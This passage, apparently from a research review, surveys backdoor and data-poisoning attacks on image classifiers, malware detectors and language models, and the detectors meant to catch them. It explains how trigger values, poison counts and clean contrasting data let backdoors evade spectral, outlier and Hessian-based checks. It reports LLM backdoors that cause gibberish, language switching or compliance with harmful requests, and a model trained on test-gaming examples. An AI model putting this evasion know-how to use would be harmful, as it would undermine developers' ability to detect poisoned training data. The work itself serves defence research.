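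A person checking the training set would see the sunglasses but have no reason for alarm, because the photographs are correctly labelled. Such photographs planted a backdoor only in exceptional cases. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, an earlier version of the work, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tested sunglasses as a trigger on five pairs of people. With a ResNet-50, the baseline failed completely for four pairs and succeeded 82 percent of the time for the fifth. In the fifth pair, the target person wore black eyeglasses in most of the clean training photographs, and even without any poison the network mistook the source person in sunglasses for the target 26 percent of the time.

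In this pair, the attack worked partly because the trigger resembled something common in the target class. That resemblance should also make the poisoned photographs harder to pick out, since dark glasses are not unusual there. Dao and colleagues cut the attack's success rate from 62 to 6 percent by removing the 34 target photographs whose representations were most like those of the source person in sunglasses. When they removed 34 photographs at random instead, the rate was 70 percent. But selective removal requires photographs of the trigger in use, which a defender looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

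The baseline's success also depended on the pair of people when the network was a VGG16, an older type of image network. It succeeded 42 to 99 percent of the time for three of six pairs and at most 4 percent for the others. Dao and colleagues found that the source person also affected success. Sunglasses covered the part of the face that the network used to recognize one source person, but not the part it used for another, and the first person was easier to disguise.

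It is an open question what a representation-level detector would find for the objects that failed as triggers. Their failure shows that the network's predictions did not come to depend on them, but its representations could still encode them. The animal classifier started from a network trained on ImageNet, which has a category for tennis balls, so koalas with tennis balls might well form a visible cluster among the koalas. That cluster would be harmless, because the tennis ball failed as a trigger.

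The attack that Dao and colleagues propose uses a visible object only at test time, although its name suggests visible objects in the training set. The poisoned training images differ from the originals only by faint noise, limited to 16 out of 255 per pixel value. In the most effective version, they choose the noise so that training on the altered images pushes the network's weights in nearly the same direction as training on mislabelled photographs of the object would. This version succeeded between 62 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the object and on how much of the network the victim retrained.

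The earlier version of the paper tested detectors on the training images and at test time, and the results were nearly the opposite of what the argument about visibility predicts. Spectral signatures detected 97 percent of the training images that contained faint noise. At test time, when the trigger object was in plain view, a detector that looks for unnatural fine detail flagged none of the photographs. Neither did STRIP, which tests whether a prediction survives blending with other images. Dao and colleagues say the first of these two detectors failed because a real object photographed in a real scene leaves no artificial traces in the pixels.

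The noise was detectable because it contained features of the source class and the object, which the network could pick up even when people could not. When Dao and colleagues amplified the noise, the outline of the sunglasses became recognizable. Small changes in pixels had produced large changes in the representation, so distance in pixel space was a poor guide to distance in representation space.

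Finding most of the poison did not always remove the backdoor. SPECTRE found 73 percent of the noisy images and activation clustering found 62 percent, but the attack still succeeded 99.7 percent of the time after retraining. Only spectral signatures reduced the success rate to zero. All three methods also discarded between 16 and 20 percent of the clean images.

#### A faint pattern in a low-variance direction

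A checkerboard that changes each pixel value by 10 out of 255 is nearly invisible but easy to detect with the right measurement. One such measurement splits a CIFAR-10 image into 512 pairs of neighboring pixels, one on a light square and one on a dark square, and averages the difference in brightness across the pairs. If the difference within a clean pair typically has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the pairs are unrelated, the average has a standard deviation of 0.05/√512, or about 0.0022. The checkerboard raises the average by 20/255, or about 0.078, which is about 35 standard deviations. Pairs in real photographs are not entirely unrelated, so the true figure is probably smaller, but the checkerboard would still be detectable if it were several times smaller.

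Ordinary principal component analysis on the pixels would still miss the checkerboard. Even if half of the class carried it, it would add only about 1.2 to the variance in its direction. If the average brightness of clean images varies by 0.1, that alone produces a variance of about 31 in the uniform-brightness direction.

None of these studies tested whether people could find the checkerboard. In the closest human test, reported in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, participants could not pick out a different faint trigger. The closest automated test used Huynh and colleagues' frequency detector, which caught every image with their unsmoothed faint pattern.

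Defenses that inspect a model's representations vary in how much poison they find. On Hayase and colleagues' mislabelled images with faint stripes, SPECTRE found nearly all of the poison, while spectral signatures found almost none. On correctly labelled images with a similar striped trigger, Lin and colleagues found 61 percent of the poison using spectral signatures and 79 percent using activation clustering.

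#### A faint pattern on very few images

Reducing the number of poisoned images to 20 does not change the figure of 35 standard deviations, because it is measured on each image separately. A detector of fine detail should therefore do as well as before. A person would have to spot an almost invisible pattern in 20 of 5,000 target-class images.

Detectors that look for the main variation within a class lose most of their signal, which probably explains why spectral signatures found none of the checkerboard images on CIFAR-10. Rescaling the pixels could help in principle if the defender knew their clean covariance exactly. After rescaling, 20 images shifted by 35 standard deviations would raise the variance in the direction of the shift from 1 to about 6, while sampling noise in 5,000 images would raise the largest variance to only about 3. In practice, the defender would have to estimate the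 covariance matrix for 3,072 pixel values from 5,000 partly poisoned images, which is difficult.

### Rare values in malware detection

In tabular data, the closest equivalent to a visible trigger, such as a sticker in an image, is a value that almost no clean example has. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (October 2026) measures both attack success and detection with every label correct, which makes it the most direct test of whether poison can be detected from the trigger alone.

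The data describe Windows programs, each as a list of more than 2,000 features. One training set has 120,000 programs from 2018 and the other 208,000 from a 2024 collection, half of them harmless and half malware. The attacker poisons harmless programs at a 1 percent poisoning rate by overwriting 17 or 19 features with fixed values, which act as the trigger. The classifier, which combines many decision trees, may then learn to treat those values as a sign of a harmless program. Attack success is the share of triggered malware that a clean model detects and the poisoned model classifies as harmless.

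The features stay the same, and only the rule for choosing their values changes. The detector is Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features until each example is alone. Unusual examples tend to be alone after only a few splits. The detector was set to flag 2 percent of the examples, so random flagging would find about 2 percent of the poison. The table gives averages over three runs in which the carriers were harmless programs resembling malware.

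| Rule for choosing the trigger's values | 2018: success | 2018: poison found | 2024: success | 2024: poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Common values with little influence, chosen one by one | 99% | 99.7% | 99% | 100% |
| Same, but values that occur together | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| Values near the top of each feature's range (95th percentile) | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |
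| Harmless-looking values that occur together | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Values from a typical harmless program | 43% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

The rarest values produced nearly perfect attacks and complete detection, as the argument about visible triggers predicts. The second rule favors common values, yet Isolation Forest still found nearly all of the poison, probably because the rule picks each value separately and creates combinations that hardly any real program has. Requiring the values to occur together reduced detection on the 2024 data from 100 to 10 percent, while the success rate stayed at 99 percent. On the 2018 data, the same change lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points.

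With randomly chosen carriers, the trigger using the rarest values succeeded only 16 percent of the time on the 2024 data, but Isolation Forest still found all of the poison. Changing the carriers therefore greatly changed the attack's success rate but barely changed how well this trigger was detected. The third row shows that a trigger can also be effective without being conspicuous.

Two other detectors showed the same general pattern. Spectral signatures found 59 to 98 percent of the poisoned examples for the first two rules, but at most 10 percent for values that occur together or lie near the top of the range. HDBSCAN, a method that groups examples by density, found 64 to 77 percent for the first two rules and 27 to 44 percent for the others.

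The detectors examined only 32 selected features. These probably include most of the 17 or 19 trigger features, which would make the defender's search considerably easier than a search of all 2,000. The experiments also changed feature lists rather than working programs, and a real program may not work with every combination of values. The reported results do not include the attack success rate after the defender removes the flagged examples and retrains.

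### What the false label contributes

In the two-class plane, the false label and the trigger both add to a poisoned example's oddity. A poisoned example from the center of the other class lies six horizontal units from the center of the target class, a squared distance of 12 when measured in standard deviations. An upward trigger of length 3 adds 18, so the label accounts for 40 percent of the total. A trigger of length 1 adds only 2, so the label accounts for 86 percent.

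Even in the plane, the total doesn't always separate into one part from the false label and one from the trigger. If the trigger of length 3 points away from the target class, the total is 27. The false label alone would give 12 and the trigger alone 3, and the remaining 12 arise only when the two are combined. With a correct label, an example moved by that trigger would be just 1.7 standard deviations from the center of its class, well within the normal range.

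The nearest comparison on real networks is Lin and colleagues' test of several detectors on CIFAR-10 with classes of equal size. They set up every attack to succeed more than 90 percent of the time. The table shows the share of poisoned images the detectors found, leaving out two attacks designed to evade detection.

| Trigger | Labels | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
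| Chessboard pattern | False | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| Blended picture | False | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| Trojan (computed patch) | False | 60% | 74% | 92% |
| ISSBA (faint pattern that differs by image) | False | 46% | 51% | 95% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | False | 60% | 23% | 94% |
| SIG (soft stripes) | Correct | 61% | 79% | 99% |
| Sleeper Agent (faint noise, trigger hidden) | Correct | 61% | 46% | 95% |
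| Narcissus (faint optimized pattern) | Correct | 12% | 9% | 96% |

Averaged over the attacks, spectral signatures found 70 percent of the poison with false labels and 45 percent of the poison with correct ones. Activation clustering found 68 and 45 percent, and RPP found about 96 percent of both. The gap of roughly 25 percentage points for the two outlier methods is the best available estimate of how much false labels help them detect poison, but it's rough because no trigger appears with both kinds of label. Detection rates differ by more than this among attacks with the same kind of label. Activation clustering found more of the correctly labelled stripes than of the mislabelled warps or patches.

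*HalluProbe* (2026) makes the weaker, safer claim that detection methods relying on inconsistent labels work less well when the labels are correct, but it doesn't measure the difference. Measuring it would require putting the same trigger on equal numbers of correctly and falsely labeled images, and also testing false labels without a trigger. Even then, the separate effects of the trigger and the false labels might not sum to their combined effect, because a false label also makes the network rely more on the trigger.

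In the malware results, every label was correct, yet detection ranged from none of the poison to all of it depending only on the trigger's values, so the label alone does not determine whether poison is detected. The evidence suggests that a person who looks at the data can easily notice a visible trigger, but will find it suspicious mainly when the label is wrong or the mark looks out of place. Automated detectors find correctly labelled poison when the trigger's values, or their combination, are rare in whatever the detector measures, or when the network's response to the trigger is unusually stable. Both visible and invisible triggers sometimes meet these conditions.

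## Effective backdoors that leave little statistical trace

The checkerboard attack succeeded 96 percent of the time, yet spectral signatures found none of its poisoned images. This is unexpected because, in theory, a backdoor works best when triggered examples lie far from clean ones, which should also make them easy to find.

Part of the explanation is that the labels help the network more than the defender. In the road-sign attack, a network in training can compare the stop signs labelled "speed limit" with those labelled "stop" and learn that the yellow square distinguishes them. A defender who examines the "speed limit" class sees only images with the same label, and has to discover from the images alone that they form two groups and in which direction the groups differ.

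Suppose representations have 100 dimensions with a clean variance of 1 in each, the target class has 5,000 examples, and 50 of them carry a trigger that shifts them by 3 in one direction. This ignores anything else a false label would add. The network can subtract the average of 5,000 clean examples from the average of the 50 triggered ones. Random error adds a vector of length 1.4 to the true shift of 3, so the estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.90 with the true one. A flat boundary perpendicular to the estimated direction, halfway between the groups, would classify about 91 percent of each group correctly.

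The same 50 examples add a variance of only 0.01 × 0.99 × 9, or 0.089, to the defender's covariance matrix along the trigger direction. Principal component analysis can't recover that direction from a sample of this size unless the added variance exceeds about √(100/5,000), or 0.14, which would require a shift of 3.8. With a shift of 3, a defender who doesn't know the direction can't find it this way, even though a model can learn the trigger from the labels.

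### A flat surface around triggered inputs

A defender can also look for traces in the trained model. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies how steeply a model's output changes near a triggered input. The analysis uses kernel ridge regression, which serves as an exact model of very wide networks. It predicts a score for an input x by adding up its similarities to the training examples,

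f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

where the weights α solve (K + nλI) α = y. The matrix K holds the similarities between all pairs of the n training examples, y holds their labels, and λ penalizes large weights.

Suppose m poisoned examples lie at practically the same point ζ, and that they alone determine the effect of the trigger. Let the target class have the label 1 and the other class 0. The poisoned examples are interchangeable, so they all get the same weight α. If k(ζ, ζ) = 1, the equation for each of them is nλα + mα = 1, and their total weight is

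S = m / (nλ + m).

The poison therefore raises the score of a triggered test input x₀ by Δf = k(x₀, ζ) S, which Granziol calls its efficacy.

The poison also changes the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. It adds a spike in one direction, equal to the squared slope of f. If the spike is large enough, the Hessian's leading eigenvector resembles the trigger, and a defender can see it. For the similarity k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²), the size of the spike is

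(r²/ℓ⁴) (Δf)².

Here r is the distance between the triggered test input and the poisoned examples, and ℓ is the length scale over which similarity fades. When r is much smaller than ℓ, the test input is almost a copy of the poison, which Granziol calls the near-clone regime. The similarity is then about 1 − r²/2ℓ², so the attack keeps nearly all its efficacy, but the factor r²/ℓ⁴ shrinks the spike toward zero. A linear model has no such regime because its slope is the same everywhere.

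For a worked example, let ℓ = 1, nλ = 10 and m = 90, so that S = 0.9.

| Distance r | Increase in the target score | Size of the spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Suppose clean data alone produce a curvature of 0.05, and an input changes class when its score rises by 0.5. If r is below about 0.23, the spike stays under 0.05 no matter how many examples the attacker poisons. Between 0.23 and 0.45, the attack starts to work before the spike becomes visible. Above 0.45, the spike becomes visible first.

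The poison in effect raises a hill in the model's score, and near-clone inputs lie on its flat top. This fits the earlier finding that noise rarely changes a network's prediction for a triggered image. The hill's sides are steepest at a distance ℓ from the center, but a defender would have to know where to look for them.

Granziol describes such attacks as "provably spectrally undetectable", which is too broad. The result concerns curvature at triggered inputs and doesn't cover the covariance of representations that spectral signatures use. The formula also omits part of the Hessian. In the table's first row, if the loss uses the attacker's label, the omitted part is about 0.09, more than ten times the spike. But it is nearly the same in every direction, so it wouldn't reveal the trigger.

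Networks trained until they make almost no errors tend to cluster each class's representations closely around their average, and Granziol argues that triggered images should join the target class's cluster. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent poison, the average representations of the nine other classes were between 5.1 and 6.2 from that of the target class. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8, less than the 2.2 for a typical clean image of the target class.

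That only partly supports the theory. The near-clone condition concerns the distance to the poisoned training examples relative to a length scale that Granziol doesn't estimate for the network. A short distance also doesn't guarantee that the poison is hidden. For example, if the spread of 2.2 is divided evenly among 100 dimensions, the standard deviation in each is 0.22, so a shift of 1.5 is almost seven standard deviations.

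### Attack success before the trace appears

Granziol tested the prediction with 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a small L-shaped mark as the trigger. As the poisoning rate rose, the attack began to succeed while the Hessian's top eigenvector still bore little resemblance to the mark. This happened whether the attacker controlled the training pipeline and chose new images to mark on every pass or could only alter a fixed set of images.

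With a fixed set, the resemblance sometimes faded again at higher poisoning rates, although the attack still worked. The trace had moved to a different eigenvector. On CIFAR-10 with 2 percent poison, for example, the mark matched the second eigenvector best, so a defender who checked several eigenvectors would have missed less.

WaNet's slight warp left a grid pattern in the top eigenvector of the Hessian even at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent. Granziol observes anecdotally that this trigger is harder to see by eye but easier to detect with the Hessian.

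As a defense, the paper adds a penalty on steep responses to the training loss L:

L + (κ/2) ‖∇ₓL‖².

A larger κ makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input, including the trigger. In the kernel model, it also always worsens the fit to the training data. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success for networks trained with 2 percent poison and randomly cropped and flipped images.

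| Passes through the data | κ = 10,000 | κ = 30,000 | κ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, clean accuracy | 80.9% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| 90, attack success | 82.1% | 72.0% | 6.6% |
| 450, clean accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% | 79.1% |
| 450, attack success | 88.2% | 82.0% | 70.7% |

After 90 passes, the strongest penalty had almost eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy was nearly six percentage points lower than with the weakest penalty. Training for 450 passes recovered four of those points, but most of the backdoor also returned. Granziol concludes that longer training improves the tradeoff, but the gain is small. At an accuracy of about 79 percent, the attack succeeded 72 percent of the time after 90 passes and 71 percent after 450.

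The theory explains the defense less well than the paper suggests. The paper treats the penalty as an increase in the length scale ℓ and concludes that the near-clone condition becomes harder to meet. But that condition requires r to be much smaller than ℓ, so increasing ℓ makes it easier to meet.

### A constant number of poisoned documents

Poison can also be hard to find because there is so little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

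The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. Perplexity rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 is enough to indicate noticeably degraded text.

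Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 percent, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula fitted to these results suggests that the required number grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the training set, or by about a quarter over that range. They caution that many other formulas would fit equally well.

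The number of poisoned examples required still depends on how the victim trains the model. With 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the required number from 20 to 90. For simple models, Peinemann and colleagues proved that one sufficiently long poisoned example can be enough.

If the number of poisoned examples stays constant, they become harder to detect as the dataset grows. In the 100-dimensional example, 50 poisoned examples have to shift by 3.8 before principal component analysis can find them in a class of 5,000, and by about 12 in a class of 500,000. The network still estimates the trigger's direction just as accurately, because the error in its estimate comes almost entirely from the 50 triggered examples.

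A larger training set does not hide poisoned documents from a detector that judges each document separately. A long run of random tokens is very unusual text, so a filter that measures predictability would probably catch it. Souly and colleagues note that such filters can raise false alarms because real data contain many oddities, and they did not test whether any detector finds their poisoned documents. A backdoor that taught the model to produce fluent but false text would presumably be harder to filter out.

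Later training can also weaken a backdoor. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5-Turbo on at least 100 German questions with English answers, the trigger worked less than 30 percent of the time. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model poisoned during pretraining, similar training brought the rate close to zero. Their experiments show that a few documents can plant a backdoor, but not that it would survive the training a commercial model receives before release.

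In another experiment, the number of poisoned examples determined how broad the backdoor was. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights trained to customize a language model. A detector tried 21 prefixes on each adapter and recorded how often each prefix triggered the attacker's behavior.

| Poisoned examples | Most effective prefix | Average over all prefixes |
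|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2% | 0% |
| 15 | 28% | 7% |
| 20 | 53% | 9% |
| 25 | 100% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 32% |

With 25 or more examples, the adapter also responded to prefixes that resembled the trigger, which makes the backdoor much easier to find by trying prefixes. With 15 or 20 examples, essentially only one prefix worked. A defender might well have missed these narrower backdoors, because the 21 prefixes tested included the real trigger, which a defender would have had to guess.

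### Clean data that strengthen the poison

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. For every poisoned request, their training set contained a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that such contrasting examples can matter a great deal.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 lists of numbers and varied the share that was poisoned, meaning that it came from a model instructed to answer in German. The trained model never answered in German when all the lists were clean or when all were poisoned. When 30 percent were poisoned, it answered in German for 58.7 percent of prompts that contained the trigger.

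In their ridge-regression example, adding clean examples of the same task shifts the model's weight from the task to the trigger. If the boundary is at a score of 0.5, the trigger alone would need five times its original strength to cross it without the clean examples, but only half its original strength with them. The clean data rotate the boundary by 72 degrees, so that it separates inputs with the trigger from inputs without it.

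Clarke and colleagues also derive the expected strength of the backdoor as a share of its maximum,

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poisoned task exactly. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists changing the response to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3 percent. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76 percent. However much clean data the training set holds, L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, that minimum was about 500.

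The type of clean data matters more than the amount. In the handwritten-digit experiment, adding clean images of 0 to 4 strengthened the backdoor, but adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 reduced its success rate from 9.8 to 6.2 percent.

Clean training data that contrasts with the harmful examples can also strengthen harmful behavior. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gaming a grading test, each with an instruction that explicitly asked the model to do so. Developers use such instructions in the hope that the model will not behave badly without them. When tested with the instruction, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time. The rate rose to 15.7 percent when only 20 percent of the training examples showed gaming and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, but it was 6.0 percent when the rest were math problems.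 These figures are each run's highest rate during training, so they overstate what a developer would typically see.

Clarke and colleagues found that diluting the poisoned data with more clean data weakened the backdoor once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. But the largest models trained by Souly and colleagues learned the backdoor from only about one poisoned document per billion tokens, far less than one per batch. In their language-model experiments, Clarke and colleagues only fine-tuned small models, so it is unclear how much contrast matters in pretraining.

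### Triggers that are ordinary features

Even a defender with unlimited data needs some way to decide what counts as a trigger. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this requires assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. An ordinary data set could plausibly include some cats wearing hats, so the data alone don't prove that an attacker added them.

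The attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network predict "tennis ball", and antlers push CIFAR-10 networks toward "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most planted backdoors, including small patches that work like the *BadNets* trigger. A detector that looks only for a pattern with a strong effect would flag these clean models too.

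The argument shows that each defense depends on an assumption an attacker can try to violate, not that every backdoor is undetectable. For instance, Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Outlier detectors assume that poisoned and clean examples have separate representations, but *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes poisoned training sets for which this separation largely disappears while the backdoor still works.

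Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with some feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more such example. A successful attack must take g from a low value without poison to a high value with all of it, so its strength has to be large somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

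To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, the defender trains 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image, the defender then fits a linear formula that predicts the networks' output on that image from which other images were in the training set. Poisoned images should raise one another's outputs, so an algorithm searches for groups of images that do this most. The defender removes the images that appear most often in these groups, usually a tenth of the data, and retrains.

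The tests covered eight attacks, half with false labels and half with correct ones. After retraining, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images for every attack, so the backdoors were practically gone. Spectral signatures left accuracy on triggered images at 31 percent or less for three of the four attacks with false labels. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An older defense, inverse self-paced learning, did better on both measures in six of the eight cases, but left accuracy on triggered images at 71 percent in the hardest case.

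The assumption failed at first for one attack, which poisoned 5 percent of the images. Half of those poisoned images were enough to create a complete backdoor, so adding one more made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. That strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. Training on random 30 percent subsets instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. But Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem by looking at the poisoned images, which a defender can't identify in advance, and few defenders have the resources for 100,000 training runs.

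### Removing what a class normally looks like

The method in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) needs only the trained model and a few clean images of each class, usually ten. Many detectors search for an input that gives a class an unusually high score, and flag the class for which the search works best. But some classes have such distinctive features that they reach high scores without a backdoor.

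Suppose a linear classifier gives an ordinary class the weight vector (5, 0, 0), and that class's clean examples lie along the first axis. The target class has the weight vector (0, 3, 1), where the 3 comes from its clean examples and the 1 from the trigger. Among inputs of length 1, the highest score is 5 for the ordinary class and about 3.2 for the target class, so the detector wrongly flags the ordinary class. If the detector instead searches, for each class, only inputs at right angles to that class's clean examples, the highest score is 0 for the ordinary class and 1 for the target class.

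The argument assumes that a class's weights are a combination of its own training examples. Standard training methods also subtract examples of other classes, so ordinary classes usually keep some score after the restriction. For deep networks, Yang and colleagues therefore replace the strict rule with a penalty on candidate inputs whose representations resemble the features they have learned matter for each class.

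They added this penalty to MMBD, a detector that looks for the largest gap between one class's score and the next highest. Their main tests used the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a high attack success rate. The table shows how often each version flagged a backdoored CIFAR-10 model and identified the right target class.

| Attack | Low rate | MMBD | With penalty | MMBD, 10% poison | With penalty, 10% poison |
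|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet (slight warp) | 5% | 90% | 88% | 98% | 96% |
| Input-aware (trigger differs by image) | 5% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 96% |
| Label-consistent (correct labels) | 5% | 30% | 76% | 78% | 100% |
| Bpp (slight reduction in colors) | 1% | 0% | 36% | 66% | 88% |

The penalty raised detection of the *BadNets* patch at a 0.1 percent poisoning rate from 82 to 92 percent, and it lowered false alarms on clean models from 14 to 4 percent. Each figure comes from only ten models, which Yang and colleagues tested five times each. The perfect score for the label-consistent attack also comes from an extreme case, because poisoning 10 percent of CIFAR-10 means poisoning the entire target class.

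The detector also identified 98 percent of models backdoored with an attack by Qi and colleagues. Poisoned examples that blend in with clean ones can still teach the model a response that the detector can find by searching the model. The detector identified only 40 and 60 percent of models backdoored with two attacks in which the attacker also controls training and uses that control to disguise the representations. With falsely labelled poison held at 0.1 percent of the training set, adding correctly labelled poison also reduced detection, from 96 to 70 percent, and adding larger amounts reduced it to 46 percent.
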